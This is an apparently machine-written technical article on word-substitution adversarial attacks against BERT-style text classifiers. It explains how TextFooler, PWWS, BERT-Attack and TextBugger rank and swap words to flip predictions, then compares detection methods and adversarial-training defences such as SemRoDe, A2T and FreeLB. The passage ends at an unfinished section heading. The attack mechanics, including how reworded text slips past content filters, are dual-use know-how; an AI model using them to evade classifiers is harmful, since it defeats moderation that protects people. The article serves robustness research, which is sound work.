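# Adversarial training against word-substitution attacks by aligning the representations of clean and attacked text

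## How word-substitution attacks work on BERT-style classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or a topic for a news item. Since 2018, researchers have built many classifiers on BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. BERT is a neural network that learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in a large body of text. These classifiers are accurate on ordinary text but easy to attack. A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. The result is an adversarial example, an altered text that the model misclassifies although it is supposed to mean the same as the original.

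*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, one of the standard attacks. It cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. Such errors matter in practice because a content filter that misclassifies a reworded insult lets it through. *TextBugger* (2018) reports that another standard attack also worked on commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. More recently, *Breaking BERT* (2025) used a gradient-based attack on a BERT model that classifies Twitter posts by sentiment. This shows continuing research interest, but it is weak evidence of how widely companies still use such models.

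The usual defence is to include attacked texts in the training data. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) observed in *SemRoDe* (Semantic Robust Defence) that the classifier's feature vectors for attacked texts seem to gather in a different region from those for clean (unaltered) texts. They therefore also added a term to the training objective that pulls the two groups together.

### From text to label

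A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words for common vocabulary and fragments of words for rare vocabulary. The encoder, the large pre-trained part of the network, then turns each token into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding tokens. In the BERT-base model that Jin and colleagues attacked, the encoder has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and it outputs 768 numbers per token. Formento and colleagues use 128 token positions per text, so their encoder produces a table of 128 rows and 768 columns. A pooling step then reduces the rows to a single vector of 768 numbers, called the feature vector h.

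The last part is a single linear layer. For each class k it computes a score, or logit:

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a vector of 768 learned weights and b_k a learned constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Fine-tuning trains this stack on labelled examples, starting from the pre-trained encoder.

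With two classes, the points where both scores are equal form a flat surface in the 768-dimensional space, and the label depends only on which side of the surface h is on. Two texts with the same h therefore get the same label, however different their wording. To change the label, an attacker only needs to find a wording that puts h on the other side, and the review can still mean the same thing to a person.

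Most test cases come from small public datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, each about 20 words long and labelled positive or negative. Formento and colleagues train on 8,500 of them. SST-2 has the same two-way sentiment task, with 67,000 training sentences. AG News has 120,000 training items of about 43 words each, divided into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

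### One attack from start to finish

The movie-review dataset MR contains the sentence "buy is an accomplished actress, and this is a big, juicy role" (Buy is the actress's surname). A fine-tuned BERT labels it positive. In an example from Formento and colleagues, the TextFooler attack changes the label to negative by replacing only one word, "juicy", with "fecund".

TextFooler begins by measuring how much each word matters to the classifier. It deletes the words one at a time, submits each shortened sentence and records the fall in confidence:

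importance of word i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

Here x is the text and y its correct label. If deleting the word is enough to change the predicted label, the importance also includes the rise in the probability of the new label. The program sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when". Much of the attack's effect comes from this ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random instead, and altered the same share of each text, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

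For the word at the top of the list, say "juicy", the program next draws up a candidate set: the words, at most 50, whose vectors lie closest to that of "juicy", with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and queries the classifier again. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, maps the old and the new sentence to vectors, and the program rejects any new sentence that falls below a similarity threshold. (The pseudocode compares the new sentence with the partly altered one, while the paper's prose describes a comparison with the original. On the first reading, small drifts in meaning can add up over several swaps.)

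If any surviving candidates flip the label, the program picks the one among them whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the swap that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word in the list, working from the altered sentence. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without flipping the label.

This kind of search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available swap at each word and never goes back, so it needs relatively few queries. TextFooler averaged 166 queries per MR text against BERT. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in their benchmark of defences, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, that genetic algorithms and similar searches usually succeed more often but need far more queries. They also found that many attacks don't limit the share of altered words and sometimes change every word in a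 sentence, so they proposed common limits. Formento and colleagues use nearly the same ones: 50 candidates per word, a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, at most 30% of the words altered, and a total number of queries no higher than 50 times the number of words. For a 20-word review, an attack can therefore alter up to six words and make up to 1,000 queries.

Allowing more candidate substitutes per word strengthens the attack a lot at first, but makes little difference beyond fifty. Formento and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT on MR with TextFooler and varied the number of candidates. Accuracy under attack was 75.8% with one candidate per word, 44.6% with five, 33.8% with ten and 13.8% with fifty. Using 100 or 150 candidates lowered it only to 12.0%.

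Formento and colleagues define similarity as 1 − (angle between the sentence vectors) / π, so the customary threshold of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians. With the limit at π/6, close to that setting, undefended BERT keeps 14.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 13.6% when the filter is made too loose to matter. Tightening the limit to π/12, a threshold of 0.92, raises accuracy to 40.4%. In this set-up, the usual filter blocks almost no attacks that would otherwise succeed, which bears on whether the swaps really preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues saw a larger effect in their own version, where removing the filter lowered accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%.

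### Four attacks and their replacement words

Most of the results in this field come from TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. All four search greedily and differ mainly in where they get their replacement words.

| Attack | Candidate source | Search order | Filter in the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest counter-fitted word vectors | Fall in confidence when the word is deleted | Part of speech; sentence similarity |
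| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; similar names for names | Word saliency combined with the best swap's effect | No sentence-similarity threshold |
| BERT-Attack | Predictions of a masked language model | Fall in the correct label's score when the word is masked | Stop words; antonyms in sentiment tasks |
| TextBugger | Nearest GloVe vectors, in the version used in SemRoDe | Greedy, word by word | Sentence similarity |

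GloVe vectors are built from counts of which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up close together, including opposites such as "east" and "west". Counter-fitting adjusts these vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms, so that a word's neighbours are more often real substitutes. Formento and colleagues point out that the original TextBugger used plain GloVe, while the version in TextAttack, a widely used library of attack code, uses counter-fitted vectors. They ran the GloVe version. Results for "TextBugger" in two different papers may therefore come from different sets of candidate substitutes. The original attack also misspells words by altering single characters, in addition to swapping words.

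PWWS stands for probability weighted word saliency. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. For a named entity such as a place or a person, the attack also considers the most frequent entity of the same type from texts of other classes. It first finds the best substitute for every word, the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label; call that reduction ΔP_i. It also measures the word's saliency S_i, the fall in probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. The order of replacement follows the product

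H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i

so a word comes early if it matters to the prediction and also has a damaging synonym. TextFooler's ranking, by contrast, takes no account of whether a good substitute exists. Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional and recurrent networks rather than on BERT. The TextAttack version of PWWS likewise imports only two constraints, one on repeated changes to the same word and one on stop words.

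A synonym list or a table of word vectors offers the same candidates for a word in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets candidates that fit the context by using BERT in its original role as a predictor of words. The attack feeds in the whole sentence, with the word under attack left visible, and takes the model's most probable words at each position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as plausible a prediction; with "cat" visible, the predictions stay closer to the original meaning. For a word that the tokenizer has split into fragments, the attack combines predicted fragments and uses the model to rank the combinations by fluency. A masked language model does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so the attack filters out antonyms, but Li and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words still get through at times.

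Formento and colleagues remove most of the other differences between attacks. They describe four attacks that share TextFooler's style of greedy search and the same sentence-similarity check, and differ only in the source of candidate words. On MR, the accuracy of undefended BERT falls to 32.6% with candidates from the masked language model, 21.2% with WordNet, 13.8% with counter-fitted vectors and 5.8% with GloVe. The order changes with the dataset, so these results don't give a general ranking of the attacks by strength. On AG News, accuracy falls to 56.2% with WordNet, 45.8% with the masked language model, 41.4% with GloVe and 30.4% with counter-fitted vectors.

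### Output scores and gradients

None of the steps above requires access to the classifier's internals. The attacker submits texts and reads the predicted label and its confidence. Jin and colleagues call this the black-box setting, which matches the general definition in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, a black-box attack relies only on queries, while a white-box attack uses the architecture, parameters and gradients. Formento and colleagues instead call access to labels or scores "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for attackers who learn nothing from the model. The important difference in practice is whether the attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's loss.

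Gradients are less directly useful for attacking text than for attacking images. An image attack can change every pixel slightly, but a text attack has to replace whole words, such as "juicy" with "fecund". A white-box text attack can still use gradients to guess which replacement would hurt the classifier most. Formento and colleagues ran one such attack on an undefended BERT, and accuracy on MR fell from 86.6% to 55.6%. TextFooler lowered accuracy much further, even though it has less access to the model. This is probably due more to how the gradient-based attack searched for words than to any general weakness of gradients.

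An attacker with full access could also shift the word vectors by small amounts without replacing any words. The shifted vectors may not match any text that a person could type. Formento and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model.

### Measuring the damage

Three percentages describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change the prediction. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attack turns into errors. An attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, so these count against accuracy under attack but drop out of the success rate:

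accuracy under attack = failed attacks / all texts

attack success rate = successful attacks / (all texts − skipped texts)

Formento and colleagues evaluate each model on 500 texts. Their undefended BERT on MR has a clean accuracy of 86.0%, so it classifies 430 texts correctly and the attack skips the other 70. TextFooler leaves an accuracy under attack of 13.8%, or 69 texts. It has therefore flipped 361 of the 430, a success rate of 83.95%. The percentages alone give the same answer:

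(86.0 − 13.8) / 86.0 = 83.95%

The attack success rate can make a poor classifier look better than it is. An attack that lowers one model's accuracy from 50% to 25% has the same success rate as an attack that lowers another's from 90% to 45%, although the second model is more accurate on both clean and attacked text.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how the experimenter configures the attack. For undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report 12.5%, the benchmark of Li and colleagues 19.1%, and Formento and colleagues 30.4%. The three fine-tuned models differ, with clean accuracies between 94.2% and 96.2%. The attacks also differ, since the two later papers cap the share of altered words, and Li and colleagues describe drawing TextFooler's candidates from GloVe rather than counter-fitted vectors. The 18-point gap between papers is larger than many of the gains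 reported for defences, so comparisons are reliable mainly within one set-up.

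## Measuring whether attacked texts form a separate distribution

Formento and colleagues attribute the errors on attacked texts to the model's final layer, which was trained only on the feature vectors of clean texts. To test whether attacked texts form a separate distribution, a researcher can run clean and attacked texts through the same model and check whether their feature vectors differ more than those of two sets of clean texts would.

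One difficulty is that most studies keep only the texts for which the attack worked. Those texts necessarily differ from most clean ones because they are on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The claim that attacked texts form a separate distribution is interesting only if they also differ in other ways.

### Plots and distance curves from SemRoDe

Formento and colleagues first plotted the feature vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat plot so that close neighbours stay close. For the two-class MR dataset, they describe four clusters, one clean and one attacked for each class. Perfect alignment would leave one cluster per class. After training with the alignment term, the clusters look smoother and the attacked ones contain fewer points.

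These plots are weak evidence. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not the distances between clusters, so a wide gap in the plot can correspond to a small one in feature space. Formento and colleagues say that the effect is hard to show with t-SNE. The colours also depend on whether the attack succeeded, so the 118 additional texts that the aligned model classifies correctly are grouped with the clean ones. The attacked clusters therefore shrink partly because the model is more accurate under attack.

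They also traced individual texts across the plot. The undefended model classified the sentence about the "big, juicy role" as negative after one swap. The aligned model did so only after three swaps in the example they print (their main text gives four). The resulting sentence, "absorbing is an accomplished actress, and this is a momentous, juicy liability", arguably no longer praised the film.

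The other evidence is the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one set of vectors onto the other. On MR, AG News and SST-2, it starts high and falls during training. These runs trained the model to reduce a different distance, MMD, so the fall is not simply the result of minimizing the Wasserstein distance directly. It is better evidence than the plots that the two groups move closer together.

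The meaning of the high starting value is less clear, because Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once and describe no comparison with randomly altered texts or between two sets of clean texts. They also generated the attacked texts only once, during the first epoch (pass through the training data). The curves therefore show the model learning to bring the representations of a fixed collection of attacked texts closer to those of the clean ones. A fresh attack on the finished model could still find texts whose representations lie away from the clean ones.

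### Detecting attacked texts from clean feature vectors

If attacked texts really lie apart, it should be possible to recognise them individually using only a description of the clean ones. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built a detector of this kind. For each class k, they fit a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k to the feature vectors of clean training texts. A new text with feature vector h then gets the score

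density_k(h) ∝ exp(−½ (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (h − μ_k))

where k is the class that the model predicts. A low score marks the text as suspicious. The expression after −½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h is from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in each direction. The fit uses no attacked texts at all.

The calculation is numerically unstable in 768 dimensions. Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalues of Σ, which measure the variance in the directions where the data varies least, were around 10⁻¹², so inverting Σ can greatly magnify small estimation errors. They therefore compressed the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, a non-linear way of keeping the directions that vary most, and then estimated each Gaussian from the most tightly grouped part of the data so that outliers would not distort it.

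The table gives some of their results for BERT as AUC percentages. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean text, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Like BERT-Attack, the BAE attack takes its candidate words from a masked language model, and it applies a strict sentence-similarity limit. The rare-word detector, FGWS, looks for words that are uncommon in the training data. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2.

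| Dataset and median length | Attack | Robust density | Plain Gaussian | Rare words (FGWS) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 161 words | TextFooler | 97.7 | 94.5 | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| IMDB, 161 words | BAE | 96.9 | 93.7 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Yelp, 152 words | TextFooler | 96.4 | 66.5 | 87.0 | 76.6 |
| AG News, 44 words | TextFooler | 96.9 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 91.0 |
| SST-2, 16 words | TextFooler | 87.7 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
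| SST-2, 16 words | PWWS | 86.6 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 73.4 |
| SST-2, 16 words | BAE | 81.0 | 76.8 | 60.3 | 67.0 |

Across BERT and RoBERTa, the robust density method had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Its AUC was close to 100 on the longer texts, so the feature vectors of most successful attacks on them are measurably unusual.

The evidence is weaker for short texts. When Yoo and colleagues allowed the detector to flag 10% of clean texts by mistake, it caught 96.6% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on IMDB but only 66.1% on SST-2. On SST-2 it caught 54.3% of PWWS's examples and 48.0% of BAE's. SST-2 is the closest of these datasets to MR, where much of the detailed evidence for SemRoDe comes from.

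The measured separation also depends heavily on the method. On Yelp, with the same model and attack, the plain Gaussian reaches an AUC of 66.5 and the robust version reaches 96.4. A weak result from a simple distance therefore does not show that there is no shift, because a better estimate may detect one.

In *DA3*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured the Mahalanobis distance from the training data for texts that BERT-Attack had altered. On SST-2, these texts were visibly further away than the originals. The difference was smaller on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. However, the model was less confident on the attacked MRPC texts. Most of them received a top probability below 0.6, while most original texts in both datasets received one above 0.9.

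Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that word-substitution attacks are easy to detect. TextFooler succeeded on 95.16% of the SST-2 texts that BERT had classified correctly. If detected attacks count as failures, the success rate falls to 91.94% with a threshold on Mahalanobis distance and to 53.47% with a threshold on confidence. The distance threshold therefore detected about 3% of the successful attacks, and the confidence threshold about 44%. The distance threshold worked much better against A2T, another word-substitution attack, lowering its success rate from 40.32% to 11.79%.

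Wang and colleagues set these thresholds strictly to avoid flagging original texts, which partly explains why they caught so much less than Yoo and colleagues did. Even so, the average distance can clearly rise while most attacked texts stay within the normal range of clean ones. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the two groups look more like overlapping distributions than separate ones.

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that hides words in the input, has a masked language model fill them in again, and looks for a change. A normal text should come back much as it was, while an adversarial one should move towards normal text. The detector reached accuracies of up to 98.4% on AG News, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. These results are less direct evidence that attacked texts are unusual, because refilling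 words could also strongly affect a text that is close to the decision boundary but otherwise ordinary.

### Random synonym swaps as a control

None of these comparisons shows whether the shift comes from replacing words or from searching for replacements that fool the model. To separate the two, Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, altered some texts with BERT-Attack and others with random synonyms, keeping the average share of altered words the same.

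Their measurement assumes that natural texts concentrate near a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface within the embedding space. They trained a generator network to produce vectors that resemble the embeddings of clean texts. One part of its input selects a piece of the manifold, and another selects a point on that piece. For a text with embedding t, the procedure samples a number of points from the matching piece and keeps the closest one, t̂. The distance from the manifold is then

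d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖

Nguyen and Luu applied this measurement to IMDB reviews with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained language model. The distances for adversarial examples clearly differed from those for the originals, while those for randomly altered texts were almost the same as for the originals. This suggests that ordinary synonym replacement does not cause the shift.

The control covers only one attack and one dataset, whose reviews are long, averaging about 314 words by Nguyen and Luu's count. Random swaps could have a larger effect in a 20-word sentence, where each word contributes more to the embedding. BERT-Attack's candidates also include some unrelated words, while the random version uses synonyms, so some of the difference may come from worse substitutes. Drawing at random from the attack's own candidate sets, at the same positions, would test this. Luu also co-authored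 SemRoDe, so the two papers come from overlapping groups.

Nguyen and Luu then used the measurement as a defence by classifying t̂ instead of t. On AG News, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 27.9% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.39% to 94.29%. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.3% to 44.2%. Moving an embedding back towards the clean ones therefore often restores the correct label, which is some evidence that the displacement contributes to the errors.

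When the generator could only produce one connected surface, it fitted the embeddings less well, and accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. This weaker version also reconstructs embeddings, so it is less likely that the defence works merely because random sampling disturbs the attack's search. However, a defence can give similar protection without modelling a manifold. SAFER, which combines predictions over many randomly reworded copies of a text, reached 39.1% on IMDB under TextFooler, and under PWWS it did slightly better than the manifold defence (41.4% against 38.7%).

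### Possible causes of the shift

Formento and colleagues cautiously suggest that the high starting Wasserstein distance could be explained by how far replacing a word moves its input embedding. This distance is large and varies between word pairs. Embedding-space adversarial training, which shifts word vectors without replacing words, uses much smaller steps, and they give 0.5 as the normal setting.

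Large steps alone probably don't explain why attacked texts leave the manifold. A random synonym also replaces one whole word vector with another, yet in Nguyen and Luu's test the resulting texts stayed as close to the manifold as the originals. The encoder seems to absorb most such changes. More plausibly, large steps give an attack many directions to try, and its search finds the few changes that the encoder does not absorb.

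Another possible cause is that the replacements tend to be rarer words, as when "fecund" replaces "juicy". According to Zhang and colleagues, FGWS is based on the assumption that attacks favour words the classifier seldom saw in training. A model has had little chance to learn how to represent texts containing such words, so it could easily place them in unusual regions of its representation space.

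The results from Yoo and colleagues suggest that word rarity matters more for some attacks than for others. With PWWS on SST-2, FGWS, which uses word frequency, matches the density method on AUC. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it catches 79.9% of adversarial examples, while the density method catches 54.3%. PWWS may well choose rarer words because it takes synonyms from WordNet and has no similarity threshold. With BAE on IMDB, the AUC of FGWS drops to 70.9 while the density method stays at 96.9, so those texts have unusual feature vectors even though word frequency is a much poorer signal. A direct test of the role of rarity would compare attacked texts with random swaps in which the new words are equally rare.

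The remaining cause is the search itself, which favours swaps that lower the classifier's confidence. Formento and colleagues write that this inherently maximises the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions, but this is too strong. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single number:

(w₁ − w₂) · h + (b₁ − b₂)

This number changes only when h moves along the direction w₁ − w₂, so the search does not reward movement in the other 767 dimensions. Attacked texts may still move in those dimensions because the encoder's outputs are correlated, but whether they do has to be measured.

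### How much of the separation comes from selection

This formula also shows that selecting only successful attacks guarantees that each one has moved h across the boundary along w₁ − w₂. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so many adversarial examples end up just past the boundary, where there are few clean texts. Four clusters on a t-SNE plot could then be two clean classes with a thin layer of low-confidence texts on each side of the boundary. Such a layer would look like a separate distribution even though its texts were unusual only in having borderline predictions.

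The density detector is also affected, because it compares each text with the class the model predicts. If an attack makes the model classify a positive review as negative, the detector compares that review with clean negative reviews. A review that has barely crossed the decision boundary is atypical of that class, wherever it lies in the other dimensions.

One way to check for this is to remove the component of h along w₁ − w₂ and measure whether the clean and attacked vectors still differ. Another is to compare attacked texts with clean texts that the model classifies with equally low confidence. A third is to compare them with clean texts that the model misclassifies. If attacked texts occupy the same regions of representation space as these misclassified texts, there is little reason to speak of a separate adversarial distribution.

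Yoo and colleagues partly address this question by also testing adversarial examples to which the model gave more than 90% probability for the wrong class, which puts them well past the boundary. On IMDB with TextFooler, the detector's AUC fell from 97.7 to 94.7 for BERT and from 98.6 to 92.9 for RoBERTa. It should have fallen much further if closeness to the boundary were the only difference between attacked and clean texts. Attacked texts therefore seem to differ in some other way too, at least in long reviews, although the high-confidence examples also contain more altered words.

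When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks among the attacked texts, detection became much worse for BAE and for a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity limits. These two attacks fail often; on AG News they succeed against BERT only 14% and 5% of the time. Yoo and colleagues note that some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, which makes them hard to detect. Together with the random-swap control, this suggests that the shift occurs mainly in altered texts that fool the model, while those that fail to fool it look much more like clean texts.

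Common attacks tend to shift text away from the training data, but attacks can be made to stay closer to it, so an adversarial example won't necessarily show this shift.

### A baseline for the Wasserstein distance

Even without any selection, a Wasserstein estimate from a small batch can look large. Formento and colleagues mention 64 texts as a typical batch size. Suppose that two batches of 64 vectors come from exactly the same distribution, a standard normal in 768 dimensions. The true distance is zero. But two random points from this distribution are typically

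√(2 × 768) ≈ 39.2

units apart, and nearly all pairs lie within a few units of this value. Matching the two batches as cheaply as possible therefore lowers the average only slightly. If the second distribution really were shifted by 10 units, the typical distance would be √(2 × 768 + 10²) ≈ 40.4. The estimate would be in the high thirties in both cases, and a real shift of 10 would add only about one unit.

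Actual feature vectors are less spread out than those in the example. Yoo and colleagues found tiny eigenvalues, which mean that BERT's features hardly vary in some directions, so the error should be smaller, by an amount that depends on the model and dataset. Formento and colleagues use a corrected form of the distance, which subtracts a term for each batch compared with itself. The corrected distance is zero for two identical batches but still positive for two different batches from the same distribution.

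Shuffling the labels shows how large a distance between clean and attacked vectors to expect by chance. The researcher pools the vectors, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again, repeating this many times. Only the amount by which the real distance exceeds these values is evidence of a shift. A second comparison, between clean texts and randomly reworded ones, shows how much of that excess comes from changing words at all.

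An attacked text usually still resembles its original, so including that original in the clean batch can make the distance between the batches smaller than it would be for unrelated texts. Yoo and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by attacking one set of test texts and taking the clean examples from another. The two batches should also contain the same proportions of each class; otherwise the distance partly measures the difference between positive and negative reviews.

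The scale of the features also affects a curve of the Wasserstein distance recorded during training. If all the feature vectors become half as long, the distance halves, although the clean and attacked texts overlap no more than before. Dividing the distance by the typical distance between two clean texts at the same point in training removes this effect.

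## Adversarial training without an alignment term

An alignment term is worth adding only if it improves on simpler ways of training with altered texts. Before SemRoDe, some of these methods added attacked texts to the training data, others shifted the word vectors without replacing any words, and one changed only how much each training example counted.

### The min-max objective

Most of these methods try to solve, or at least approximate, the same problem:

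min over θ of E_(x, y) [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over training examples, and S(x) for the set of permitted versions of the text x. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss on any permitted version, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the common formulation of adversarial training in all fields, including image recognition.

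For images, gradients make the inner maximum fairly easy to approximate. For text, which changes only by whole words, the attacker has to search through combinations of substitutes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count the possible rewordings of a text with N words and M substitutes per word:

(M + 1)^N − 1

A 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes for each word has about 1.4 × 10³⁴ possible versions. Limiting the attack to six altered words still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁴. That is too many to check, so a greedy attack such as TextFooler tries around a thousand at most and stops when the predicted label changes. The example it returns may have a much lower loss than the worst one, so a model trained on it can remain vulnerable to rewordings the search never tried.

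Even this partial search is slow. Yoo and Qi needed 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews with TextFooler. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days. The worst rewording also changes as the model learns, so the search should ideally be repeated after every weight update, as it is in adversarial training on images. Yoo and Qi considered this impractical for text, partly because the Universal Sentence Encoder can occupy up to 9 GB of GPU memory alongside the model being trained.

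### Training on attacked texts

The simplest remedy is adversarial data augmentation. The researcher attacks some of the training texts, keeps the successful results with their original labels, and adds them to the dataset. The alternative is to give the attacked texts their own term in the loss:

loss = L(clean texts) + α · L(attacked texts)

Augmentation and a separate loss term differ mainly in how much weight they give the attacked texts. If there is one attacked text for every ten clean ones, augmentation makes the attacked texts one eleventh of the training examples. A separate term with α = 1 gives them half of the total weight, if each term is averaged over its own texts. This could explain why a separate term helped BERT slightly against TextFooler in the MR comparison by Formento and colleagues, while augmentation did not.

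Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (Attacking to Training), makes the attack cheap enough to repeat before every epoch. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which takes one run of the model per word. A2T instead uses

importance of word i = ‖∇_(e_i) L‖₁

where e_i is the input vector of word i. The expression adds up the absolute values of the gradient for that vector, and one forward and one backward pass produce it for every word in the text. This change alone roughly halved TextFooler's running time, to 8,760 seconds. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with DistilBERT, a smaller network that needs a tenth of the memory. The complete attack took 5,988 seconds.

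Training starts with one epoch on clean texts. Before each of the next three epochs, the program shuffles the data and attacks texts until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the size of the training set. It then trains on the clean and attacked texts together. Yoo and Qi's formula gives the two losses equal weight, but with these proportions only about one training example in six is an attacked text.

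A2T lowered the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70%. It also helped against a version of the attack that takes its candidates from a masked language model, and training on that version helped against the original. Both attacks used strict similarity limits and seldom succeeded even without a defence, so these results are weak evidence about stronger attacks.

In another test, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified over 70% of the IMDB and Yelp examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT. This is easier than resisting a new attack, because the search for those examples had targeted a different model. Some of the benefit may also come from more varied training data. Yoo and Qi found that adding texts translated into German and back could also improve robustness, although it sometimes reduced robustness on the small MR dataset.

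### Gradient steps on word vectors

Embedding-space adversarial training avoids the search over words. It adds a table δ of the same shape to X, the table of word vectors that enters the encoder. The entries of δ can change continuously, so the gradient can again guide the inner maximisation. The usual limit is ‖δ‖_F ≤ ε, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

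Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖_F ), with g = ∇_δ L(f_θ(X + δ), y)

Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ becomes larger than ε, the projection Π shrinks it back to size ε. After K steps, the model trains on the final X + δ. This takes K extra forward and backward passes for each weight update.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, make better use of those passes. The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the model's weights at almost no additional cost. PGD discards the weight gradients from the intermediate steps, while FreeLB keeps them. For each batch, it works as follows:

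1. Draw δ₀ at random and set the accumulated weight gradient G₀ to zero.
2. For t = 1 to K, run the model on X + δ_(t−1) and add its weight gradient to the total: G_t = G_(t−1) + (1/K) · ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δ_(t−1)), y).
3. Within the same step, move the perturbation: δ_t = Π( δ_(t−1) + α · g / ‖g‖_F ), where g is the gradient for δ_(t−1).
4. After K steps, update the weights once: θ ← θ − τ · G_K, where τ is the learning rate.

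The model therefore trains on K versions of each text, from the random starting point to the second-last perturbation. Zhu and colleagues compare this to training on a batch K times as large, hence the name FreeLB, for "free large-batch" training. They were mainly interested in accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

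Li and colleagues tested this approach against word-substitution attacks and suspected that ε, the limit on the size of δ, was too small. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% with PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% with FreeLB. At ε = 1 the limit had no effect, because the steps were too few and too short to reach it. Their variant FreeLB++ therefore drops the projection and controls the size of δ through the number of steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. PGD with the larger limit did almost as well as FreeLB, so most of the improvement came from the larger limit and not from FreeLB's reuse of gradients.

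Against BERT-Attack, the wider limit raised PGD's accuracy from 31.5% to 45.3% but did not help FreeLB, which went from 43.6% to 42.5%.

InfoBERT adds two loss terms based on mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *DSRM*, say these terms are meant to help the model find stable features. They list InfoBERT as a defence outside adversarial training, whereas Formento and colleagues and Li and colleagues class it with the embedding-space methods.

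CreAT comes closest to the idea behind distribution alignment. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, noticed that ordinary gradient attacks sometimes fool the classification layer while hardly changing the encoder's output. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense reasoning task, these attacks moved the output no more than random noise did, and training on them lowered BERT's accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%. CreAT therefore chooses the perturbation that maximises

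D(correct label, prediction for X + δ) − τ · cos( h(X), h(X + δ) )

D measures how wrong the prediction is, h is the encoder's output, and τ here sets how much moving that output counts. With CreAT, accuracy on HellaSWAG was 40.5%.

The attack in CreAT pushes the altered representation away from the clean one, and training then teaches the model to classify the altered one correctly. The loss has no alignment term to pull the two representations back together. CreAT's robustness results are hard to compare with those for other defences because Wu and colleagues mostly used fixed collections of difficult examples, including AdvGLUE, and did not run a new attack on each model. Continuing BERT's pre-training with CreAT raised its average on AdvGLUE to 39.1%, compared with 36.4% after the same amount of ordinary pre-training.

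### Searching between a word and its synonyms

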